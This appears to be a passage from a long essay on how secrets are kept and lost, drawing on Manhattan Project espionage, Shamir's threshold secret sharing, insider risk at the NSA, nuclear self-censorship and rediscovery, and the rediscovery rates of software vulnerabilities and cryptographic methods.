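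The project also knowingly accepted risky people, because it was short of experts and in a hurry. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later explained that security decisions had to serve the completion of the bomb and that speed "was paramount". His trust in Oppenheimer seems to have been justified, but weighing each person's risk against his usefulness offers little protection against a spy who seems useful and harmless.

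Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, argued for taking on risky scientists even when the project could manage without them. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions, and Bush overruled it. According to Wellerstein, Bush reasoned that scientists who might be security risks should perhaps join the work, sworn to secrecy and under observation, because this would limit what they could spread. The argument makes sense when an expert already knows most of the background, as any well-read physicist then did. But joining also gives the expert new secrets, and observation works only if the observers notice suspicious behavior.

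The project's own checks exposed none of the three. Fuchs was caught through Venona, a US Army program that decrypted Soviet intelligence messages. In 1949, investigators matched code names in the messages to facts about his life, and a British interrogator led him to believe that he could keep his job if he confessed. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. He then identified his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. The decrypted messages also exposed Hall, but the government never prosecuted him because he admitted nothing and it would not reveal in open court that it could read Soviet messages.

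### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. Estimates of how much time espionage saved differ by several years. The Department of Energy thinks it probably saved at least 12 to 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, concludes that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb on their own by 1951 or 1952, which would put the gain at about two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, thinks it is an open question whether espionage saved any time.

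The case that spying helped the Soviet Union a great deal begins with its first bomb, which closely copied the American plutonium device. A simpler design existed, but it needed a kind of uranium that the Soviet Union could not easily separate from its poor ore, and the Western Allies had bought up most of the good ore. Plutonium avoided that shortage but required the harder implosion design, which Fuchs and Hall supplied. Because several people had been told the same secret, the Soviet Union could check one spy's report against another's. A second independent report made it less likely that the design was American disinformation, which mattered to the leaders of the Soviet project because they had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

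On the other hand, most of the Manhattan Project's effort had gone into producing bomb material, not into design, and stolen designs could not replace the factories needed to produce it. The Soviet Union also had strong physicists and competent engineers. Holloway explains that they could use the stolen information because they were so advanced, but the same skill would have let them manage without it in a few more years. They also had a legal source in the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that the US government published in August 1945. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of the problems they had to solve.

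Gordin is doubtful because Soviet scientists distrusted what the spies sent. They checked and rechecked it, which took so much work that they may have gained little over doing the research themselves. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right, and the first Soviet bomb followed the stolen design so closely that it is hard to believe they gained nothing. But the objection doesn't show how much they gained, and the same paper calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess, though one from the most thorough historian of the Soviet program.

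Even the smaller estimates are a substantial share of the American lead. If Holloway is right, the United States would have been the only country with the bomb for six or seven years without the spies, who shortened that period by between a third and two-fifths. The Department of Energy's minimum implies a cut of a fifth to a quarter. Gordin himself accepts that espionage "surely saved much uncertainty", which matters because a program working alone might have been unlucky. Stalin refused in 1948 to support a North Korean invasion of the South but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new weapon would deter the Americans. Even a modest delay to the Soviet bomb might have changed that decision.

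### Dividing a secret exactly

Groves gave each person a meaningful piece of the secret, and such a piece always reveals something about the whole. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. He started from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

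Shamir's solution treats the secret as a number. In a t-of-n threshold scheme, a dealer gives each of n people one share. Any t of them can combine their shares to recover the secret, but with only t − 1 shares, every possible value remains equally likely.

The method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and so on. Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer wants any three of five people to be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

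q(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x²

The dealer then works out its value at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, here 17. This gives the shares 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The dealer hands them out and destroys the parabola. The first three holders can recover the secret from a rule that holds for every parabola:

secret = 3 × (first share) − 3 × (second share) + (third share) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

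Other groups of three use a similar rule. If only the first two holders conspire, they can work out that the secret is the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret, so they have learned nothing about it. More computing power would not help, because their two shares do not determine the secret. A real scheme uses a much larger prime so that nobody can simply guess.

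Suppose that five people hold a secret and that each defects with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. If all five know it, the chance that at least one betrays it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If recovering it takes three shares, at least three people must defect, and the chance of that is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

This is about 0.1 percent, nearly 200 times lower, with the same five people.

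A higher threshold also makes it easier to lose the secret. People die, forget passwords, lose their shares or refuse to cooperate. The table also includes an invented 10 percent chance that any given share is unavailable when the group needs it.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that defectors can recover the secret | Chance that the group loses access to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
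| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring all five shares makes betrayal almost impossible, but it gives the group a 41 percent chance of losing access to the secret. Three of five is a reasonable compromise for most purposes. Shamir recommends this kind of ratio because the group can still recover the secret after losing two shares, and a thief who steals two of the other three can't. He also warns that a minority may use its shares as a veto. In a three-of-five scheme, any three people who withhold their shares can stop the other two from recovering the secret.

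The scheme handles staff departures better than most controls do. When someone leaves, the dealer can draw a new curve with the same secret and issue new shares, which cannot be combined with the old ones. A former employee who kept his old share can then use it only if enough others kept theirs from the same set.

The 0.1 percent figure is based on the holders acting independently, and a shared grievance can raise it sharply. For example, each holder might have a 2.5 percent chance of defecting, which rises to 52.5 percent if an event with a 5 percent probability occurs. Each holder's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least three defect is 2.7 percent. This case seems more realistic, since the spies at Los Alamos all believed in the same cause. Shamir says that one unfaithful executive would need at least two accomplices, but the executives would not have to know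 about each other if they all sold their shares to the same buyer.

### Why an idea cannot be divided this way

Threshold schemes suit encryption keys, passwords and files, because nobody has to think about a key to use it. In Shamir's example, a company lets any three executives sign a check. Each inserts a card holding a share, and a machine combines the shares, signs the check and destroys its temporary copy of the key. The executives never learn the key, so they can later betray only their own shares.

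A laboratory can use a bomb design only if its physicists understand it. A single share of the design would be a meaningless string of digits, so a physicist who held it could not look for errors or suggest improvements. If three colleagues combined their shares and read the result, each would know the whole design from then on. The scheme could have protected the files at Los Alamos from Greenglass, but not from Fuchs, whose job required him to understand them.

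An organization can divide ideas among people only by something like Groves's method, giving each person part of the problem and accepting what that part reveals. How well this works depends on the problem. The staff of a uranium plant can do much of their work without knowing how the bomb is assembled, although they still need to know which hazards could kill them. People trying to find out why a complicated machine fails may have to see all of it. The twenty engineers who know about a dangerous flaw could put their test results under a three-person key, but whoever repairs the flaw must understand it.

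### The people who run the locks

Someone has to maintain the systems that keep compartments apart, and that person can often get at what is in all of them. Feynman gives an example from shortly after the war. The Los Alamos library kept its secret documents in a vault with armed guards. Frederic de Hoffmann, who decided which documents the laboratory could declassify, grew tired of going to the vault and had a copy of every document put in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened one by guessing that de Hoffmann had used the digits of a well-known mathematical constant, and the same combination opened the other eight.

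Computers made this problem much worse. Edward Snowden, who revealed the PRISM program in 2013, had worked as a system administrator for contractors of the National Security Agency. Analysts at the agency could normally open only the material their own work required, but administrators had to move files, make backups and repair accounts across many programs, so their privileges extended across the boundaries between them. Snowden copied documents about a wide range of surveillance programs, far more than a specialist in any one of them could normally have reached.

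In June 2013 the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that it was introducing a rule requiring two system administrators for certain sensitive work, such as copying data to a portable drive. In August he said that the agency planned to replace about 90 percent of its administrators with automated systems. In terms of a threshold scheme, the two-person rule raised the number of people needed for a theft from one to two, and automation would reduce the number who could attempt it.

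An invented example shows how much each change might help. Suppose an agency has 1,000 administrators, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting in a given year. The chance that at least one defects is 63 percent. Cutting the number of administrators to 100 lowers that chance to about 10 percent. If the agency keeps all 1,000 but has them work in fixed pairs, the chance that both members of any pair defect is only about 0.05 percent. If administrators can choose their own partners, any two defectors could pair up. The chance that at least two of the 1,000 defect is 26 percent, though they would still have to find each other.

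A two-person rule is therefore much stronger if the organization assigns the pairs and changes them unpredictably. It also requires a partner who understands what the other person is typing and is willing to stop him. An agency can reduce its dependence on administrators by encrypting files and giving the keys to other people, so that administrators can move files but not read them. Shamir's scheme can then protect the keys. Neither measure would have stopped Fuchs or Hall from memorizing their own work.

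## Independent rediscovery: how long a secret lasts if nobody leaks it

An organization can lose a secret even if its staff never leak it, because outsiders may discover it independently. Vetting, compartments and two-person rules do nothing to prevent this. Holloway estimates that Soviet physicists would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 even if Fuchs and Hall had told Moscow nothing. Scientists can try to slow rediscovery by not publishing their results, as nuclear physicists first tried to do in 1939, before any government had asked them to.

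### Szilard's campaign

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, newly arrived in England as a refugee from the Nazis, was looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei when he realized that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. They also thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

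In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while to Szilard it meant assuming the danger was real. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed he had given up, and in March it published the discovery that fission does release neutrons.

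Physicists at Columbia had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the result. Fermi disagreed, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay the Columbia papers. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

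Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but not print the papers. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a team in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but went along with it.

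Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If a rival published first, his team might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected manuscripts circulating in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Finally, he had learned of an American news release suggesting that the Washington team had announced the neutrons in February, but that team had seen a different effect, too weak to sustain a chain reaction.

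The Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy and published. On April 22 the French team reported three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their result made a chain reaction look easier than it is. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

Both Joliot-Curie and Fermi believed that physicists everywhere were working hard on the question, but Weart finds that only one other group was doing a similar experiment when the French made their discovery. A team that overestimates its competition has a strong reason to publish, because it wants the credit and expects others to make the discovery soon anyway. Joliot-Curie was roughly right about the speed of rediscovery, though. Two laboratories on different continents had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, so an agreement among all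 the known groups might have gained only a modest delay before another group found them too.

### Breit's committee and what its silence gave away

Szilard continued to withhold what he could. In February 1940 he finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the journal not to print it. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. When he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side this time. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission. Turner had not realized this was the easiest route to a bomb, and he agreed to delay publication.

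The weakness of this method became obvious in June, when two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not seen any connection between their work and fission. A voluntary system fails if a researcher does not know that his result is dangerous, and telling him why spreads the secret further.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a better way by persuading the National Academy of Sciences, which he had recently joined, to set up a committee on publications. As chairman of its uranium subcommittee, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group would let harmless papers through and circulate the others to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would get credit later rather than lose it. Within weeks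 he controlled publication on fission throughout the United States, without government involvement. German troops were overrunning France at the time, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier.

The system kept results out of the journals, but readers could still notice that they had disappeared. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to a discovery he had made about fission. He found none, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. Without any leak, he correctly inferred that they had moved to secret work on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British program, so his letter was probably not the decisive warning.

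Fermi's carbon measurement was withheld, and Weart argues that publishing it might have led German scientists to a different approach and "conceivably" changed the course of the war. A reactor of the kind both sides were considering needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbed too many. They turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never got enough of it.

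Later historians, including Mark Walker, have disputed this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities could explain the high absorption in the graphite. On Walker's account, the army's research office understood that purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive, given that it expected to get heavy water from Norway. The office would then have learned little from Fermi's figure, though it might have seen that the purification was worth paying for. Germany also gave its project far less money and labor than the United States gave the Manhattan Project, so even with a working reactor it would have been a long way from a bomb.

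### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s anyone could read a great deal of physics that had been secret or unknown in 1940. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much protection the remaining secrets gave. The "Nth country" was whichever country might be next to build a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has released the main surviving records of the experiment.

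In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use published literature, unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they could not tell from an expert's reaction whether they were on the right track.

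The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three and ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The participants put in about three person-years in total. They did not learn whether the design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its force would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

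The experiment gives a rough estimate of how long a few able people need to rediscover a basic design once they set out to do so. It does not show that any three physicists could have done it. Frank doubted that they could, because the laboratory had recruited these three from the top quarter of American physics doctorates. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. Their isolation may have been imperfect too, since their report had a section on "possible security leaks" at the laboratory and in the open literature.

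Nobody built anything in the experiment, but in an appendix to its report, C. R. Henry estimated that facilities for producing the bomb material would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Frank added that design work also relied on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with others rather than from documents. Secrecy about the basic design therefore protected the United States from a determined small team for only a few years, while the cost and difficulty of making the material protected it for much longer.

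### Secrets at birth and the *Progressive* case

American law treats rediscovery of this kind as if it were a leak. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the revised Act of 1954 kept. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. An official has to decide to classify most other secrets, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

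Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden therefore needed security clearances to work on a design they would invent themselves. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources to show how easily a terrorist might do so, and the government classified his work.

A magazine soon tested the rule in court. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, had commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had no clearance and no classified documents, but he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from published material, officially permitted visits to weapons plants and interviews with people who knew the field.

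The government sued in March 1979, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. American courts very rarely do this. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren reasoned that wrongly barring the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. Morland and his editors refused security clearances because the clearances would have limited what they could write. As a result, they missed the closed hearings about their own article, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there.

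While the magazine appealed, a researcher working for the defense found that Los Alamos had mistakenly put reports with weapons data on the open shelves of its library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of what Morland had worked out. The government dropped the case as moot, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government can control an idea that a private citizen had without its help.

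The central idea was about 28 years old by then, and four other countries had already tested hydrogen bombs. The lawsuit may have done more to confirm the idea than the article could have. Readers might otherwise have doubted a freelance journalist's physics, but the government's alarm suggested that he had come close. The case also drew the attention of people like Hansen, who set out to show that the information was already public. Because the lawsuit helped prompt his letter, the letter is not a clean example of independent rediscovery.

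### Measuring rediscovery in software

These cases show that rediscovery happens, but there are too few to estimate how often. Software flaws provide better data, because thousands of people search the same programs and often leave dated records. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can use it to break into other people's computers, or report it so that the maker can fix it. Keeping the flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else is likely to find it, but leaves the agency's own citizens exposed if criminals will find it within months.

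*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined software flaws that a private research group had found and kept from the software makers. CyberScoop reported that, for a given stock of these flaws, others had discovered 0.87 percent after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, but according to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and a quarter lasted a decade or more. Neither the severity of a flaw nor the popularity of the program helped predict which flaws would last.

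In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris found much more rediscovery (*Taking Stock*, 2017). They used the records of four software projects to count how many serious flaws at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws examined | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android operating system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
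| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures. In the first version, Herr and his coauthors counted some automatic duplicates from Google's testing system, and repeat reports by the same person, as rediscoveries. Correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

Part of the remaining gap comes from differences between the flaws in each study. RAND's private group was looking for flaws that an attacker, such as a government, could use, and these are probably harder to find than the average bug. The flaws in the four projects were all serious, but many were ones that no spy agency would have bothered to keep. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that researchers reported the most severe flaws more than once 16.9 percent of the time, compared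 with 28.1 percent for the next level down.

The two studies also count different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw in a private collection became publicly known. Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties, one of which could be Google's testing system, reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Some of these paired reports may not be fully independent, because many researchers use the same tools and follow one another's announcements to find promising places to look.

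RAND's sample is also much smaller, at 207 flaws. Only about 127 of them have good dates, and RAND did not publish the data. The larger study can miss rediscoveries because its count usually stops when the maker fixes a flaw, after which people gain little by reporting it. Records can be incomplete even before the fix. In 2014 two groups found Heartbleed, a dangerous flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

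RAND's rate is probably the better guide to a stock of carefully chosen flaws, and the higher rates to flaws in popular software that many people are searching at once. Not all practitioners accept RAND's figure, even for chosen flaws. Brown, of the security company Exodus, told Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average shelf life he had seen was closer to one year. Neither study measures how often a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw and also keeps quiet about it, which is what worries critics most, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out.

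### Two ways to lose a secret

Leaks also expose software flaws that agencies keep secret. From 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals used one of the flaws those tools exploited to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world. Herr and colleagues note that outsiders had found and fixed only one of five serious flaws in the tools before the release. The theft exposed the other four before outsiders rediscovered them.

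To combine the two risks, let L be the hazard rate for leaks and R the hazard rate for rediscovery, both per year. If both rates are constant and independent of each other, they simply add up:

chance that the secret survives t years = e^(−(L + R) × t)

expected life of the secret = 1 / (L + R)

Suppose the yearly leak rate, L, is 0.30 and the yearly rediscovery rate, R, is 0.20. The secret's expected life is then 1 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 2 years. Halving the leak rate raises it to 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9 years, and ending leaks raises it to 5 years. No security measure can raise it further, because outsiders are still searching. These are averages. At the original rates, the secret has a 37 percent chance of lasting more than two years and a 50 percent chance of being lost within about 17 months.

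The value of better security depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, as these invented cases show.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Expected life, leak rate 0.30 | Leak rate 0.15 | No leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.43 years | 0.47 years | 0.50 years |
| 0.20 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.02 | 3.1 years | 5.9 years | 50 years |

If outsiders are likely to find the secret within six months, perfect security adds less than a month. If they would need fifty years on average, leaks are almost the only danger, so stopping them makes the secret last much longer. In the middle case, stopping the second half of the leaks adds more than twice as much time as stopping the first half, so a modest improvement in security may look disappointing even though a thorough one would be worthwhile.

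The formula also helps with the twenty engineers, whose competitor is about two years behind. If that means a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a year, and each person leaks at the highest rate Grimes estimated, twenty people can expect to keep the secret for 1.98 years and two hundred people for 1.82 years. Hiring 180 more people therefore shortens the secret's expected life by about two months, which seems worthwhile if the larger group can repair the flaw and the smaller one can't. With a rediscovery rate of 0.02 a year, hiring them would shorten it from about 40 years to about 14.

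### When the rates change

Rediscovery of a secret can become much more likely after a related discovery, a cheaper instrument or a public demonstration of what is possible. From 1933, Szilard worked on nuclear chain reactions more or less alone for over five years. Once fission was discovered, physicists in many countries knew where to look, and within about two months teams in Paris and New York had found the neutrons that fission releases. Anyone making a prediction from those first five years would have expected the secret to last far longer than it did.

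The formula e^(−(L + R) × t) doesn't work if the rates change. The exponent must instead add up the rates for each year, so the secret's chance of surviving to a given date depends on when the dangerous years come. Changing rates also affect how much harm a leak does. If the rediscovery rate is a constant 0.20, a leak gives outsiders the secret five years early on average, even if the secret has already lasted for decades. But if a competitor is making steady progress and will reach the answer in exactly two years, a leak today saves him two years and a leak in 23 months saves him only one month, so protection is worth most at the beginning.

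In other cases the rate of rediscovery falls over time. A constant 5.7 percent chance of discovery each year would have exposed 56 percent of RAND's flaws after 14 years, well above the 40 percent that Ablon and Bogart found. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of the flaws were reported a second time within a month. At that pace more than half would have been reported again within a year, but only about 10 percent were. Fixes explain part of the slowdown in Chrome, because they remove the reason to report a flaw again. But a mixture of easy and hard secrets would produce the same pattern, because the easy ones would tend to be found first.

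Suppose that half of an organization's secrets are easy to rediscover, with a rate of 0.5 a year, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 0.05. Outsiders will find about 22 percent of them in the first year. After five years, nine in ten of the surviving secrets are hard ones, and outsiders will find only about 8 percent of the survivors in the sixth year. A secret that has lasted a long time is therefore probably hard to rediscover, provided that its owner would have noticed if outsiders had found it. British cryptographers learned that outsiders had rediscovered public-key cryptography because the outsiders published it, but a rival government or company would have kept quiet.

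A partial leak can also speed up rediscovery. A rumor about which approach succeeded, for example, may give outsiders too little to copy but save them years of searching. A security measure can also speed up rediscovery if people notice it, as Flyorov noticed the silence of the journals and Hansen noticed the lawsuit. Suppose an organization with a leak rate of 0.30 and a rediscovery rate of 0.20 suddenly stops publishing and halves its leaks. If competitors infer from its silence where to look, and the rediscovery rate rises to 0.35, the total remains 0.50 and the secret's expected life remains two years.

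## Cryptography: attempts to keep a science and its weaknesses exclusive

Until about the 1970s, governments had modern cryptography almost to themselves. According to a lecture published by the Blavatnik School of Government (2021), this was partly because of the computing power it required and partly because both ends of a line had to be supplied with identical keys. The NSA and its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), could therefore make discoveries that few outsiders were looking for. GCHQ had one discovery, a new way of making codes, to itself for only a few years, but IBM and the NSA kept another, a way of breaking codes, quiet for about sixteen years.

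### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

In ordinary encryption, the sender and the receiver use the same secret key, which somebody must first deliver to both of them. Public-key cryptography makes this delivery unnecessary. Each person has two keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. This works because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to recover the primes from a large enough product.

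A related method lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. The first person secretly picks 6, divides 3⁶ by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The second secretly picks 7, divides 3⁷ by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The first then raises 11 to the power 6, the second raises 15 to the power 7, and each divides the result by 17. Both get a remainder of 8, which is their key and was never sent. An eavesdropper could find the key in this example by trying every possibility, but not if the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

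James Ellis of GCHQ was the first to see that people could communicate securely without a shared secret. The armed forces struggled to manage huge quantities of secret keys, but everyone thought it obvious that secure communication required them to share some secret, Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a system in which the receiver added noise to the line and then subtracted it. An eavesdropper could know exactly how the system worked and still hear only noise. Ellis realized that encryption could do something similar, and in 1970 he wrote a proof. He had no practical method, and by his own account his number theory was too weak to find one, but his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods.

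Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and then Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's work. The MIT method is called RSA after its inventors' initials.

| Discovery | Written up at GCHQ | Made public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
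| A method using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. GCHQ disclosed all this in December 1997, and Diffie accepted its claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ had kept its work secret for almost 28 years, but for more than 20 of those years anyone could read about the same ideas in a journal.

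The agencies did not expect the rediscovery. *Non-Secret Encryption*, by the NSA historian Bomgardner, describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis judged that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. They worked it out a month later. In October an NSA official recorded that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the method, was "a 'SECRET' no longer". The NSA also missed a chance to intervene before RSA came out. According to its declassified internal history of the Cold War, the agency reviewed Rivest's application for a research grant but found the wording so general that it "did not spot the threat".

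It is hard to show that losing this secret harmed the agencies much. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler feared that better commercial devices would hamper the agency's codebreakers, and that a better-educated outside world would hurt them more. Forty years later, Bomgardner concluded that the cryptologic world "did not end". But he was writing for the NSA's own history center about a man it was honoring, and outsiders cannot check which foreign messages became unreadable.

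Publication clearly brought benefits. Diffie and Hellman's paper introduced digital signatures as well as public-key cryptography. Digital signatures let a reader check who wrote a message, and Ellis's history describes nothing comparable at GCHQ. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, acknowledged in his MIT speech *Front doors and strong locks* (2016) that the agency had not been keen to share its work with academics outside government. He explained that early public-key systems needed expensive computing and that the internet later made them essential.

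### Differential cryptanalysis, a secret that lasted

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked companies to propose a cipher for protecting unclassified data. IBM's proposal became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. According to the NSA history, the agency gave the leader of IBM's team a clearance and worked with him on the design. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that at the time nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyze the cipher.

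IBM published the whole DES cipher but not the reasons for its design, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in it. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, later disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the designers had known a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened DES against it. After talks with the NSA, they decided not to publish their design rules because doing so would reveal the method, and the United States would lose an advantage over other countries.

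The method compares pairs of messages that differ in a way the codebreaker has chosen. DES mixes a secret key, k, into the message by an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. If both messages, m and m′, receive the same key, it cancels out when the codebreaker compares them:

(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

The codebreaker can follow the difference partway through the cipher without knowing the key, then use patterns in the results to work out the key.

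Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the method in 1988 and published it in 1990. Others were close to discovering it. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 against a Japanese cipher called FEAL, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in work on a later version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir's attack on full-strength DES required about 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key. Coppersmith considers this infeasible in practice.

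Coppersmith's account flatters his own design, but *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) supports it. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, which would be a strange coincidence if the designers had not known about differential cryptanalysis. They add that Coppersmith refused to tell them whether it was the strongest attack his team knew.

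Because the method was secret, other designers did not know to protect their ciphers against it. Biham and Shamir used it against full or shortened versions of FEAL, Khafre, REDOC-II and LOKI, most of which had appeared while IBM and the NSA were keeping quiet. FEAL's designers had called their cipher better than DES in several ways. People who relied on these ciphers had weaker protection than they thought, which suited an agency that wanted to read foreign messages but not the American companies that bought the ciphers. The silence also damaged confidence in DES, even though its secret design rules made it stronger.

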